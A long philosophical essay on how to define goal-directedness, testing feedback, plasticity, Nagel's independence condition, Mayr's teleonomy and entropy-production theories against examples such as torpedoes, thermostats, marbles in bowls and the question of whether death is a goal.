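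Suppose a torpedo has a microphone on each side of its nose and steers towards the louder side. Its reference state is equal loudness on both sides, which normally means it is pointing at the ship. The ship stops its engines. The torpedo runs on in silence until its battery is flat, and then sinks. Its final condition is lying on the seabed, but its reference state was a heading towards the ship the whole time.

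Requiring feedback therefore excludes the seabed as a goal, but only because the goal is now the reference state instead of the final condition. The two coincide only when the torpedo hits. A thermostat can have a reference state all winter without reaching a final condition. This definition also solves the problem of when to stop watching, since an observer can read the thermostat's setting on any day. But Jonas was attacking the earlier definition, and his objection to it stands.

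The new definition also has problems. An observer usually has to open the machine to find the set-point, but the 1943 method was supposed to ignore what is inside. A set-point is also not enough by itself. If someone tilts a bowl by a few degrees, the ball comes to rest in a different place, so the bowl's angle determines where the ball rests in roughly the way the float's position determines the water level. The defender again needs the separate energy supply to distinguish the two cases.

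Bedau pointed out that defining a system's goal as the state it tends to maintain gives a defective system the wrong goal. A thermostat whose thermometer reads 3 degrees too low will hold a room at 23 when its dial is set to 20. Judged by behaviour alone, its goal is 23, though most people want the answer to be 20. The mechanism does balance at 23, and the number 20 is on the dial because a manufacturer printed it there for the user.

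It is also easy to look for the reference state in the wrong place. Rosenblueth and colleagues defined a goal as a condition, but they also wrote of "signals from the goal", as if the goal were the ship or the mouse. A condition that the object hasn't reached yet can't send signals. The sound comes from the ship, and the standard for comparing the two microphones is built into the torpedo. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, listed four blunders that he thought had delayed a revolution in psychology. One of them, a mistake of this general kind, was applying the control-system model with its signals and functions wrongly identified.

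### The exchange with Taylor

Taylor and two of the 1943 authors argued over the definition in a single volume of *Philosophy of Science* in 1950. Their exchange came three years before Jonas's critique and raised many of the same issues.

Taylor thought that "teleology" in the 1943 sense only superficially resembled the concept philosophers had used. *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (Malapi-Nelson, 2015) reports Taylor's best-known example, a torpedo that a ship pulls in by a rope tied to its nose. The torpedo reaches the ship, and the rope corrects its course when something knocks it aside. Taylor argued that the torpedo should therefore count as teleological by the 1943 standard.

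The example fails as it stands because the rope supplies the energy and the torpedo is passive. It is easily repaired by giving the torpedo a motor that provides nearly all the thrust, so that the rope only keeps the nose pointing at the ship. The behaviour is then active, it ends in contact with another object, and something reduces each deviation. A defender of the definition can still answer that the rope steers by pulling, whereas sound in a microphone only directs a rudder that the torpedo turns with its own power. Jonas draws this contrast, but it doesn't appear in the 1943 paper.

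Rosenblueth and Wiener replied without Bigelow. They complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in the paper. According to Malapi-Nelson, they treated some of his points as merely verbal and others as not worth answering, and referred him to their 1945 paper on scientific models. Malapi-Nelson thinks their strongest point was that Taylor still relied on a simple Newtonian picture of causes, while they had complex systems in mind. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why a torpedo on a rope should fail the definition.

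They describe a car that follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down", in a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. It would probably make none to an analysis of the steering, because the car turns left when the man dodges left in either case. If a human driver would brake on seeing that it was the wrong man, an engineer could in principle make the mechanical car do the same by adding a device that recognises faces.

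The example is partly circular, though, because its description already includes the purpose. An observer who had seen only the car's path before it hit the man might have concluded that it was escorting him home.

In his rejoinder, Taylor agreed that they had clarified their position and removed some of the difficulties. He also accepted their complaint that he had criticised their account of purpose without offering his own, and he supplied one. In his view, behaviour is purposeful when the agent desires something and believes that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He used "belief" so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him counts as having believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

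Taylor's account deals easily with goals that don't exist. Suppose a woman searches her coat for keys that fell down a drain an hour ago. She is plainly looking for her keys, and Taylor can say that she wants them and believes they may be in the coat. The 1943 definition is hard to apply here, because the keys send her no signals and her search will never end in any relation to them.

He also excludes the ball, the clock, the gas and the tea, since none of them believes anything. But he then excludes the thermostat and the torpedo too, and his broad sense of "belief" makes that harder to justify. If a man can believe in a chair just by sitting down on it, Rosenblueth and Wiener could ask why a torpedo that turns left doesn't believe that the ship is on its left.

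The rejoinder comes closest to Jonas on how an observer finds a machine's goal. Taylor had argued that this is difficult to do without quietly bringing in some human purpose. He now cited the philosopher C. A. Mace, who had argued in 1935, eight years before the definition Jonas was attacking, that any state that actually results from a supposedly teleological process can plausibly be selected as its goal. Jonas's objection is largely an application of this idea to death and entropy.

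### Jonas's pilot

Jonas had a separate argument against feedback, which doesn't depend on the word "final". *Naturalized Teleology* reconstructs it as a thought experiment. A human pilot steers a torpedo into a ship. The purpose belongs to the pilot, and the torpedo is the instrument. If a regulator connecting the sensors to the rudder replaces the pilot, it is just another mechanical part with no purpose of its own. Jonas also thought it made no sense for the purpose to pass suddenly to the torpedo as a whole. So feedback may be necessary for purpose, but it is not sufficient.

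Jonas summed up the mistake as confusing serving a purpose with having one. Nahas (2025) defends a similar distinction in *Organisms as Agents*. A knife has an extrinsic purpose, which comes from its maker or user, whereas organisms are intrinsically purposive because they direct their activity towards their own growth, survival and reproduction. Rosenblueth and colleagues also called the torpedo "intrinsically" purposeful, but they meant only that seeking a target is part of how it works.

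The examples of the pilot and the car driver are nearly the same. Both start with a person steering a machine towards a victim, then replace the person with a mechanism that steers equally well. Rosenblueth and Wiener concluded that the behaviour still has a purpose because it hasn't changed, while Jonas concluded that the machine has none because the person who had the purpose is gone. We can't tell from the thought experiment alone who is right, because the answer depends on whether purpose is a feature of behaviour or of something behind it.

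The example of a decoy gives Jonas some support. Suppose the ship tows a noisemaker on a long cable, and the torpedo steers into that instead. The torpedo has made no error by its own set-point, because the sound was equally loud on both sides until the end, but the crew that fired it has failed to sink the ship. The purpose of sinking the ship is therefore different from the torpedo's reference state, and is most naturally attributed to the crew.

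But this shows only that the torpedo doesn't have the crew's purpose. It could still have a goal in a weaker sense, such as making the sound equally loud at both microphones. Jonas's argument about the regulator is also less strong than it looks, because no single nerve cell in the pilot's brain wants to sink a ship either, and nobody concludes from this that the pilot doesn't want to.

Jonas's claim that the torpedo as a whole has no purpose then rests on its being an instrument. A guide dog is also an instrument, since it serves its owner's purpose of crossing the road, but it has purposes of its own, such as getting its dinner. Serving someone else's purpose doesn't prevent a thing from having its own, so Jonas needs another reason. He argued that a torpedo, unlike a dog, has no needs.

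## Does it help if the end is reached by varied routes despite disturbance?

Several philosophers tried to define having a goal as reaching the same end by varied routes and despite disturbances. If a torpedo is knocked off course, its rudder brings it back towards the ship, whereas a mug of tea moved into a colder room ends up colder than it otherwise would have. An observer can see this difference without opening either object or settling Jonas's question about whether a torpedo has needs.

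### Perry on maintaining an equilibrium

Perry contrasted a clock's tendency to run down with the tendency to *maintain* an equilibrium. The latter makes sense only if something upsets the equilibrium and the system responds by restoring it. A clock would have this tendency only if some mechanism rewound the spring whenever it went slack. The evidence for such a mechanism would be that its action regularly matched the disturbances, however they varied.

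Perry's formula for this was E + R = C, where E is the action of the environment, R is the system's response and C is a constant result. Suppose a house at 20 degrees loses 150 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. It loses 1.5 kilowatts when the outdoor temperature is 10 degrees and 3 kilowatts when it is 0. If the boiler supplies as much heat as the house loses in each case, the loss (counted as negative) and the supply add up to zero, and the house stays at 20 degrees.

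As with the steered torpedo, the response has to draw on a separate reserve of energy. For example, a crumb in the windpipe weighs very little but can set off a violent cough.

Perry thought a candle flame fails this test. A gust bends the flame, and afterwards it returns to its old shape, but the flame does nothing to oppose the gust. Once the wind drops, the original causes act as before. The ball in the bowl is similar. If a steady draught pushes a 10-gram marble sideways with a force of 0.02 newtons in a round bowl with a radius of 10 centimetres, the marble comes to rest about 2 centimetres from the bottom and stays there until the draught stops. A house with a good thermostat, by contrast, gets back to 20 degrees while the window is still open.

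The result need not be the same every time, as long as it follows an orderly series. Perry's example was growth. Suppose the environment contributes 1, 3, 5 and 2 in turn, and the organism responds with 1, 0, −1 and 3. The totals are 2, 3, 4 and 5. When the total reaches 10, growth stops and the organism only maintains what it has. Perry had earlier treated maturity and death alike, but this formula separates them. A growing plant adjusts its responses to its circumstances in a way that brings it to maturity, but it makes no such adjustments to bring about its death.

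Perry did not call these adjustments purposeful in the strict sense. Given the rule that E + R = C, the boiler fires because the room has cooled, and the constant result only describes what the house does. He preferred to keep words like "purpose" for adjustments that can themselves change, but he accepted that it would not be nonsense to call the thermostat's temperature good and an open window bad.

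### Three formal versions

Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel each turned this idea into a technical definition between 1950 and 1961. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, classes them as "system-property" theorists, who hold that a system's present organisation makes it goal-directed, whatever its history or its designer's intentions.

Sommerhoff's term, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), was directive correlation. It involves three moments. An earlier event c affects both the environment, E, and the system's response, R, and these together produce a later outcome, G. The response is directively correlated with the environment if, over some range of values of c,

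- a change in c changes both E and R,
- each resulting pair (E, R) leads to G, and
- mismatched pairs do not lead to G.

In the heated house, c is the outdoor temperature at noon, E is the heat lost over the next hour, R is the heat supplied and G is a room at 20 degrees. At 10, 0 and −10 degrees outdoors, the house loses 1.5, 3 and 4.5 kilowatts, and the heating supplies the same amount. If it supplied only 1.5 kilowatts against a loss of 3, the room would be cold. This example fits a thermostat that measures the fluctuations outside, like the one in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*. Most household thermostats measure the room instead, so the room has to cool slightly before the boiler responds.

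Braithwaite's *Scientific Explanation* (1953) relies on plasticity. He started with a system in a given state and considered all the sets of outside conditions it might meet. The sets under which it reaches the outcome G form what he called the variancy:

V = {f : the system, starting in state s under conditions f, reaches G}.

Behaviour is plastic if its variancy V has more than one member, and more plastic the larger V is. If the boiler's maximum output is 4.5 kilowatts, the variancy of the heated house includes outdoor temperatures down to −10 degrees. At −15, the room cools to 15 degrees even with the boiler at full output. The ball's behaviour is plastic too, because the ball reaches the bottom of the bowl in warm or cold air and after any knock too weak to send it over the rim.

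Braithwaite thought explaining behaviour by a goal was most useful when an observer knows the variancy from experience and can't work it out from the causes. Anyone who knows a little mechanics can work out the ball's variancy, so mentioning a goal adds nothing. But a heating engineer can do the same for the thermostat, so mentioning a goal would add nothing there either.

Nagel gave the fullest version in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He described a system by several variables that can compensate for one another. For the house, let A be the heat escaping and B the heat supplied, with 3 kilowatts of each on a freezing day. In outline, the system is "directively organised" towards a state G if four things are true.

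1. A change in A alone would take the system out of G. Someone opens a window, a third more heat escapes at any given temperature, and without a response the room would cool to 15 degrees.
2. B changes so as to keep the system in G or bring it back. The boiler's output rises to 4 kilowatts and the room stays at 20.
3. The same change in B would have taken the system out of G if A had not changed. With the window shut, 4 kilowatts would have heated the room to nearly 27.
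4. The variables are independent, meaning that at any moment a given value of one is compatible with any value of the other.

Nagel took the condition of independence from Sommerhoff, and it is meant to exclude the marble in the bowl. When the marble is 2 centimetres from the bottom, the force pulling it back is about 0.02 newtons, and at 4 centimetres it is about 0.04. The force can't be 0.04 newtons at 2 centimetres in that bowl. The distance determines the force, so the force can't compensate for the distance. In the house, by contrast, heat can escape at 3 kilowatts whether the boiler is at full power or off because the fuel has run out.

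### Every route leads to death

Plasticity alone makes Jonas's problem worse. A field mouse dies whether it was born in a barn or a hedge, and whether it eats well or starves. It may die from cold, infection or an owl attack. Braithwaite's variancy for the mouse's death therefore contains every set of conditions the mouse could meet, while the variancy for finding its next meal is much smaller.

This is a particular problem for an observer who has to infer goals from past results. Tugby reports that the philosopher Lowell Nissen called such accounts "trial and success" theories, because observers credit a kind of system with a goal after seeing it achieve the same outcome under many conditions. Death fits that description better than catching mice does, since a cat may miss nine mice out of ten but will always die eventually.

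Adding persistence to the definition of a goal doesn't necessarily rule out death. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) defines persistence as a tendency to return to a trajectory after a disturbance. If the trajectory is just "on the way to death", then a vet who cures a cat of pneumonia disturbs that trajectory only briefly, since the cat will soon be on its way to death from something else.

Under Tugby's stricter definition, a persistent system makes changes that compensate for disturbances, meaning things that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. But nothing would have prevented the cat's death altogether, so there are no disturbances to compensate for. The claim that the cat compensates for all of them is then true only in the empty sense that someone with no children has fed all their children. To exclude death, the definition has to require that some disturbance could prevent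 the outcome if the system did not respond.

Nagel's first condition does this, and so does Sommerhoff's requirement that mismatched pairs of environment and response miss the outcome. A mouse that runs for cover when it meets an owl eventually dies, and so does one that sits in the open. Since every pairing leads to death, the mouse's responses are not directively correlated with its environment with respect to dying, though they may well be with respect to reaching its burrow.

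### Two risks of death

A defender might reply that an organism's goal is a more specific condition, such as death at about a certain age. Some events would then count as disturbances, and the observer could check whether anything compensates for them.

Suppose cats kill 2 per cent of the birds on an island each year and disease kills 1 per cent, whatever the birds' ages. When risks are constant, mean survival time is one divided by the total yearly risk, which here is 1/0.03, or about 33 years. If someone removes the cats, it rises to 1/0.01, or 100 years. Every bird still dies, but on average 67 years later, and nothing brings the average back to 33 years. For that to happen, disease would have to become three times as deadly because the cats had gone.

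By comparison, the house needs 3 kilowatts of heat to stay at 20 degrees on a freezing day. Sunshine through the windows supplies 1 kilowatt and the boiler supplies the other 2. When a cloud blocks the sun, the thermostat makes up for the lost heat by raising the boiler's output to 3 kilowatts, and the room stays at 20 degrees. If the boiler had kept supplying 2 kilowatts, the room would have cooled to about 13 degrees.

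The wound clock behaves like the birds. If someone fully rewinds an eight-day clock on the fourth day, it stops on the twelfth day instead of the eighth, and no part of it runs faster to make up the time.

On a real island, removing the cats might let the birds multiply until food ran short, and starvation would then replace some of the missing deaths. Ecologists call this compensatory mortality. However, it keeps the population roughly steady at the number of birds the island can feed. And when an individual bird responds to danger, it usually acts to delay its death.

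The test doesn't exclude death in every case, and it probably shouldn't. Many infected cells destroy themselves, which stops the virus from multiplying in them. Some viruses block the enzymes that carry this out, but the block can trigger a second pathway that kills the cell. Here one cause of death does make up for the loss of another. It seems reasonable to say that the death of an infected cell can be a goal, at least in the thin sense in which 20 degrees is the thermostat's goal. This gives no reason to think that death is the goal of life.

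| Outcome | Does the system reach it under varied conditions? | Does a response make up for disturbances? | Are disturbance and response independent in Nagel's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball at rest in the bowl | Yes | Yes, if the slope's pull counts as a response | No |
| Clock stopped | Yes | No | There is no response |
| Gas evenly spread | Yes | Yes, if the net flow of molecules counts as a response | No |
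| Organism dead | Yes | No | There is no response |
| Thermostat's room at 20 degrees | Within limits | Yes | Yes |
| Torpedo touching the ship | Within limits | Yes | Yes |

### Does independence exclude the ball?

Requiring compensation rules out death and the stopped clock, but ruling out the ball and the gas depends on the condition in the last column, which is the most disputed. Nagel accepted that a further condition was needed, because persistence and plasticity alone would apply to "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored" (quoted in Bedau).

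The philosopher Andrew Woodfield objected that the condition excludes too much. In a house with a working thermostat, a loss of 3 kilowatts goes with a supply of 3, and a loss of 4 goes with a supply of 4. The heat supplied therefore depends on the heat lost, just as the pull on the marble depends on the marble's distance from the bottom. The two amounts of heat would be independent only if the thermostat were broken.

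In 1977 Nagel revised the condition to require that disturbance and response be independent except for the balance the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor of a steam engine, a pair of weighted arms that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. If an engineer disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. The laws of nature don't connect the two, so the connection must come from how someone built the machine. If the laws of nature did connect them, Nagel said, the engine would no longer count as goal-directed.

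Bedau replied that a bowl is also a structure, and that shattering it destroys the marble's tendency to return. This isn't quite the same as disconnecting the governor, which leaves both variables free to take any value, because a marble on a flat floor has no sideways pull on it. But the objection is stronger if we change the bowl's shape instead of shattering it. Two centimetres from the centre, the pull is greater in a steeper bowl, and it is outwards on an upturned bowl. The laws of nature therefore connect distance with force only when the bowl's shape is given. Nagel can still point out that the marble has no separate supply of energy, but that is the repair by feedback, and it makes his condition of independence unnecessary.

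One problem is that Nagel never made clear which variables must be independent. Bedau considered the possibilities using a series of pendulums. Each pendulum comes to rest at the bottom of its swing and has no more of a goal than the marble does.

Bedau considered several stricter conditions for goal-directedness, and none of them works. Requiring two independent variables doesn't rule out a pendulum hanging from a rubber band, which is affected by gravity and by the local temperature, because temperature alters the length of the band. Requiring two independent restoring forces doesn't rule out a steel pendulum above a magnet. Requiring the two forces to work in coordination does rule out the magnetic pendulum, but it also rules out the kidneys and muscles that keep a mammal's blood at the right concentration, because each responds to the water in the blood and neither to the other. The philosopher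 Robert Van Gulick suggested that the connection between disturbance and response must not be simple and direct. In response, Bedau imagined hanging one pendulum from another, powering the magnet from a distant waterfall and making the length of the rubber band depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The pendulum would still have no goal, even though the connection would be extremely indirect.

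These examples are persuasive against any definition that relies on complexity. They are weaker against the idea of compensation, because a rubber band that changes length with the weather does nothing to bring the pendulum back.

Even where the variables are clear, independence depends on which laws someone knows. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, notes that Nagel accepted this and regarded it as an honest admission about the state of science. Nagel had already moved towards this view in 1961. Before Newton, people thought that falling stones and rising smoke were seeking their natural places, and later physicists reclassified both as having no goal. Nagel therefore left open whether the distinction between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis. If it doesn't, his condition shows only that physicists today have no use for describing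 the ball as goal-directed, not that the 1943 definition was wrong to count it as such.

The observer also has to choose the outcome. Conant and Ashby, who restated Sommerhoff's scheme as part of a theory of regulation, began with the set Z of all events that may occur, such as everything that might happen at an airport. Effective regulation ensures that the outcome falls in G, the subset of good events. Whoever applies the scheme must already know which events are good. Ashby seems to have noticed something like this, since he filed an entry in his 1961 notebook under directive correlation and "need for goal", according to *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*, an index to his notebooks.

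This is a smaller problem than it was for the 1943 definition. An observer can propose any G, including a crash, but the system may fail the test for it. If the controllers change their instructions with the weather so that aircraft land safely, the instructions are directively correlated with the weather in respect of safe landings but not of crashes, because almost any other instructions would cause more crashes.

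### The mouse that never comes out

In 1959, the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two difficulties for accounts of this kind. One was that the goal-object may be absent. Suppose a cat crouches at a mousehole with no mouse in it. The cat is presumably trying to catch a mouse, yet no chain of causes leads from its crouching to a catch. The case is like that of the woman searching her coat for keys that have fallen down a drain.

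The other difficulty was multiple goals. Braithwaite could stop requiring that the behaviour reach its goal, but then the observer needs some other way to tell what the goal is. If nothing comes out, the crouching is compatible with wanting a bird as well as with wanting a mouse.

The usual reply appeals to what would have happened in other circumstances. If a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased it, and if the mouse had dodged, the cat would have turned. Tugby thinks this reply is probably the best option for a system-property theorist, and Sommerhoff had already framed his definition this way. Scheffler answered that the cat would also have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared, yet nobody would conclude that it was crouching at the hole to get cream.

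A defender can answer the cream example by varying the circumstances more carefully. The cat would have gone to the cream just as readily from a cushion, so crouching contributes nothing to getting cream, though it does contribute to catching a mouse. If there were a second hole with fresh droppings beside it, the cat would probably crouch there instead, but it would not change where it crouched if its owner put the cream somewhere else. This applies Sommerhoff's test to the posture, and it excludes the cream and, for the same reason, the cat's death as goals. But the test cannot decide between some goals, such as catching a mouse and catching a vole, because crouching at a hole is equally good for both.

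Tugby describes a more general problem, which philosophers had already met when they tried to define dispositions such as fragility by what would happen under certain conditions. Suppose the cat's owner would have put down salmon at the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would have lost interest in the mouse and not caught it, although it had been waiting for one all along. A defender of the definition can add that the cat must keep the relevant psychological and physical properties for long enough. This deals with the salmon, but not with a bird of prey that only wounds its victims because unusual shadows always make it misjudge its strike. The bird keeps all its properties, so the definition wrongly implies that its goal is to wound.

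Woodfield suggested considering what would happen without obstacles. But nobody can list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the proposal becomes trivial, since even a stone on a windowsill would reach the ground if nothing prevented it.

Because of these failures, Tugby explored a different approach, in which goal-directedness is a real property of certain systems, perhaps a kind of power. This property explains what the systems would do and isn't defined by it. He didn't claim to have proved that goal-directedness can't be defined in terms of behaviour. His alternative avoids the counterexamples, but saying that goals are real properties doesn't help anyone decide whether the marble has one.

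Barandiaran and Rama allow for failure in another way. They treat a goal as a temporary attractor in an organism's interaction with its surroundings. Behaviour directed at a goal must begin as an action related to it, adapt to disturbances or try other strategies along the way, and end in a meaningful manner. The organism can meet this last condition by registering success and moving on to something else, by persisting, or by giving up coherently. The cat that leaves the hole after an hour and tries the barn can therefore have had a goal that it never reached.

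This restores some of the importance that Rosenblueth and colleagues gave to the end of behaviour, without allowing every ending to count. A cat stops chasing and starts eating once it has caught a mouse, but it doesn't register its own death and then do something else. It is still difficult to say what registering success is without first knowing what would count as success. Barandiaran and Rama try to solve this problem by connecting each goal to the way the organism maintains itself as a whole, which is a much stronger requirement than any of Nagel's.

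### Goal-directedness by degrees

Braithwaite allowed behaviour to be more or less plastic, but the arguments over the marble were about whether it had any goal. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and the biologist Daniel McShea (2020) point out that philosophers have long sought necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness without agreeing on them. They postpone that search and instead treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, with at least two partly independent components.

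Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree has some merit, because compensation comes in degrees. A radiator valve that opens in proportion to the shortfall leaves the room slightly cold for as long as the window is open. A marble in a steep bowl shifts less in a draught than a marble in a shallow one. Even if nearly everything has some goal-directedness, the concept may still be useful, just as temperature is useful although every object has one. Jonas's objection would then matter only if death and equilibrium were as goal-directed as catching a mouse.

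Death and maximum entropy might still count as goals. Death gets the highest possible score for plasticity, since an organism reaches it from every starting point. Its score for persistence depends on how the observer describes the trajectory. A bird described as "on the way to death" never leaves that trajectory for long, but one described as "on the way to death at 33" doesn't return to it when someone removes the cats. A scale therefore needs a rule about how precisely to specify the trajectory, or the same bird can score both high and low for persistence.

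McShea also explains what produces persistence and plasticity. In *Upper-directed systems*, McShea (2012) argues that organisms, thermostats and torpedoes all consist of an entity moving within a larger structure, which guides it in a general way without fixing every detail of its movement. In the later version, which he calls field theory, a bacterium swims up a chemical gradient that extends far beyond it. When it strays off course, it is still in the gradient, which can guide it back. The torpedo is in a similar position within the sound that spreads out from the ship.

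The theory doesn't require intentions, and McShea and Babcock use it to argue against a sharp division between systems that can intend, seek or prefer and systems that can't. They think such either/or distinctions tend to hide undefended assumptions. The theory also avoids one of the difficulties Scheffler raised, at least for simple organisms, because a bacterium can follow a gradient after its source has gone.

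But a bowl is a larger structure that contains a marble and guides it to the bottom from wherever it starts. McShea could answer that the bowl and gravity fix the marble's path exactly, whereas the chemical gradient does not fix the path of the tumbling bacterium. That would exclude a marble in still air, but not one in a gusty room, which wanders in ways the bowl does not determine and keeps returning to the bottom. Field theory also counts trends that follow a thermodynamic gradient as goal-directed, so it may imply that the cooling tea has a goal.

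## Can thermodynamics tell running down from pursuing an end?

A mug of tea cools until it reaches equilibrium with the room, while a living mouse stays far from equilibrium until some time after its death. A physicist can measure this difference without knowing what the mouse wants, so thermodynamics might define goals better than the variety of routes did. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr used physical law to identify processes that have no goal. Some physicists and ecologists gave entropy a positive role in the behaviour of living things. Jonas began from the fact that an organism has to keep working to exist.

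### End points and programmes

Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, complained that philosophers had used the Greek word *telos* for two things. The telos of a fertilised egg is the adult it develops into. But some writers also used the word for the moment when a process stops. In that sense, the telos of a rainstorm is the end of the rain, and day is the telos of night. Mayr called the first a goal and the second an end point. Every process caused by natural laws eventually reaches an end point, but in his view this doesn't give it a goal.

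Mayr drew this distinction in 1974, coining the word "teleomatic" and narrowing the meaning of "teleonomic", which the biologist Colin Pittendrigh had introduced in 1958. A *teleomatic* process reaches its end state through natural laws alone, such as gravity or the second law of thermodynamics. It stops when it has used up its potential, as when a red-hot iron bar cools to room temperature, or when something blocks it, as when a stone hits the ground. A *teleonomic* process is goal-directed because of a programme, by which Mayr meant "coded or prearranged information" that controls the process and leads it towards a goal. MacNeill (2006), in *Teleological and Teleonomic*, gives a beaver's dam-building as an example. The programme is material and exists before the process begins, so the future goal does not have to cause the process.

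A striking clock illustrates the distinction. In many old clocks, a disc with notches at increasing distances round its rim lets the hammer strike once at one o'clock, twice at two and so on. The disc is prearranged information in a fairly literal sense. But nothing on it makes the clock stop, which happens when the spring has no tension left. Striking three is therefore programmed, and running down is teleomatic. Most deaths are teleomatic too. A blackbird's genes help to build its wings and its habit of feeding its young, but they contain no instructions for being caught by a particular cat.

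Some deaths are harder for Mayr to rule out as goals. A female octopus stops eating while she guards her eggs, and dies at about the time they hatch. In 1977 Jerome Wodinsky reported removing the optic glands, which lie near the eyes, from brooding females. They left their eggs, started eating again and lived much longer. Something inside the octopus therefore brings about her death, and it looks very much like part of a programme. Mayr could reply that natural selection shapes each programme according to the value of the end point it reaches, and that the value here lies in the eggs. That is probably right, but it identifies the goal by the programme's history, since the programme itself leads to both the care of the eggs and the mother's death.

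Mayr's view of machines changed. In "Cause and Effect in Biology" (1961), in a passage reproduced on the mailing list Darwin-L (1993), he wrote that an individual's genetically coded action is "no more nor less purposive" than that of a suitably programmed computer. According to MacNeill's summary, Mayr's 1974 paper also allows programmed behaviour in man-made machines. By 1992, he considered human artefacts "only analogs", yet in the same year's paper he also held that a programme's origin is irrelevant to its definition. By that standard, a computer that controls a boiler has a programme as much as a beaver does. When he called artefacts analogs, he may have been thinking of his own earlier example, loaded dice, which contain a weight but no instructions. An old thermostat with a dial and a metal strip falls somewhere between the dice and the computer.

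### Can an observer detect a programme from behaviour?

Mayr wrote that biologists infer that a programme exists from the behaviour of whatever carries it. But he defined a programme in terms of a goal, so an observer has to recognise behaviour as goal-directed before inferring that a programme controls it.

The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels asked why we shouldn't say that a stone is programmed to fall, since anyone can predict that it will fall when released. Mayr answered that if a falling stone killed a hiker, Engels would have to say that it was programmed to kill that person. This is a poor reply, because Engels could say that the stone was programmed to fall and that the hiker was there by coincidence.

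Mayr had a better answer to Nagel, who had used radioactive decay to make the same objection. All lumps of uranium decay by the same laws, whereas programmes are highly specific and often unique. A duck's egg and a hen's egg in the same incubator, for example, hatch into a duck and a hen. An experimenter can also change a programme's instructions while leaving almost everything else alone. Filing an extra notch in a clock's disc makes the clock strike the wrong hour with the same spring and hammer, whereas a falling stone has no comparable part to change.

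This is good evidence for a programme, but the clockmaker had to open the clock to find it. Like the appeal to a set-point, Mayr's distinction therefore gives up the 1943 method of looking at behaviour only from outside. The two differ because Mayr did not consider negative feedback essential. He argued that feedback helps an animal reach its goal more precisely, but that what matters is the mechanism that starts the behaviour. A snake's strike can be teleonomic even if the snake cannot correct it.

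Hulswit (1996), in *Teleology*, rejects the line between the two kinds of process. He finds the meaning of "coded or prearranged information" unclear, and argues that without those words Mayr's definition also fits the law of gravity, which controls a stone's motion and leads it to an end. That is true, but the definition relies on those words to exclude gravity. Hulswit adds that an athlete who runs as fast as he can uses up his potential, just as cooling iron does. Mayr can reply that the athlete's goal is the finishing line, even though the run ends in exhaustion.

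Hulswit prefers the view of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that a final cause is a general kind of result, not a particular future event. The signs of a final cause are that a process can reach the result in different ways and that the process is irreversible. Peirce thought the spreading of a gas had a final cause in this sense, though he suggested the weaker word "finious" for such processes. He therefore accepted part of what Jonas later treated as absurd. Death also has both signs, since animals reach it in many ways and never return from it.

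But Hulswit also requires that a final cause explain the tendency of the process, and he needed this requirement to answer Mayr. In 1974 Mayr had argued, much as Jonas did, that if survival or reproductive success could be the goal of evolution, then extinction could be the goal of every evolutionary line, because 99.9 per cent of them have become extinct. Hulswit replied that extinction does not explain the process that produced the line. The same reply excludes death as a blackbird's goal, but it relies on explanation rather than on either of Peirce's two signs.

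Nahas criticises Mayr more broadly in his 2025 thesis. He classes the genetic programme among "artifact models", which treat an organism as if someone had designed it, and argues that a goal must originate in an agent to whom an observer can ascribe it. A punched card can hold instructions for weaving a rose without having that as its own goal. If a programme gives an organism a goal of its own, something about the organism besides the programme must explain why.

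### Present entropy and the rate of its production

Jonas's argument was about the entropy of a system's present state. Other theories are about the rate at which a system produces entropy, a different quantity that can support the opposite conclusion.

Suppose the mug of tea that starts at 80 degrees holds a quarter of a litre. At first the tea gives off about 48 watts, and the total entropy of the tea and the room rises quickly. An hour later the tea is below 24 degrees, and the total entropy is higher but rising about 200 times more slowly. At equilibrium it reaches its maximum and stops rising. Something that aimed to produce entropy as fast as possible would therefore have to avoid the state of maximum entropy.

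Eric Schneider and James Kay made this second quantity central to *Life as a Manifestation of the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (1994). They argued that when an outside gradient (a difference in temperature, pressure or concentration) pushes a system away from equilibrium, the system resists by every available means, including life, and so breaks the gradient down. On this view, ecosystems should get better at degrading the energy of sunlight as they mature.

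Their evidence included measurements Luvall and Holbo had made from an aircraft over a forest in Oregon. An infrared scanner recorded the surface temperature, and the researchers estimated what share of the absorbed solar energy went into processes such as evaporating water instead of leaving directly as infrared radiation. The share was about 62 per cent for a quarry and 90 per cent for a Douglas fir forest some 400 years old. The old forest was also about 26 degrees cooler than a nearby clear-cut.

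These differences are large, but they don't show that the forest's purpose is to degrade gradients. Trees lose water mainly because the leaf pores they must open to take in carbon dioxide also let water out. Many cacti open theirs at night, when they lose less, which fits a need to save water but makes very little sense if their goal is to evaporate as much as they can.

The quarry is also a problem, because hot bare ground produces most of the same entropy per joule without growing anything. If we treat sunlight roughly as heat from a body at 5,800 kelvin, a joule that the old forest absorbs and releases at 299 kelvin produces only about 9 per cent more entropy than a joule that the clear-cut releases at 325. A wildfire degrades the energy in the trees far faster than their own metabolism could, though the living forest might use more sunlight over the following century. An observer who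 wanted to treat degradation as the goal would therefore have to choose a period over which to measure it, which brings back the problem of when to stop watching.

Schneider and Kay's proposal is related to the hypothesis of maximum entropy production, according to which a system with several possible steady states settles into the one that produces entropy fastest. In 1975 Garth Paltridge applied an idea of this kind to the earth's climate. Heat flowing from the tropics to the poles produces entropy. Production would be zero if no heat flowed, and almost zero if so much flowed that the temperatures became equal. It is greatest somewhere in between, and Paltridge's simple model put the climate close to its observed state.

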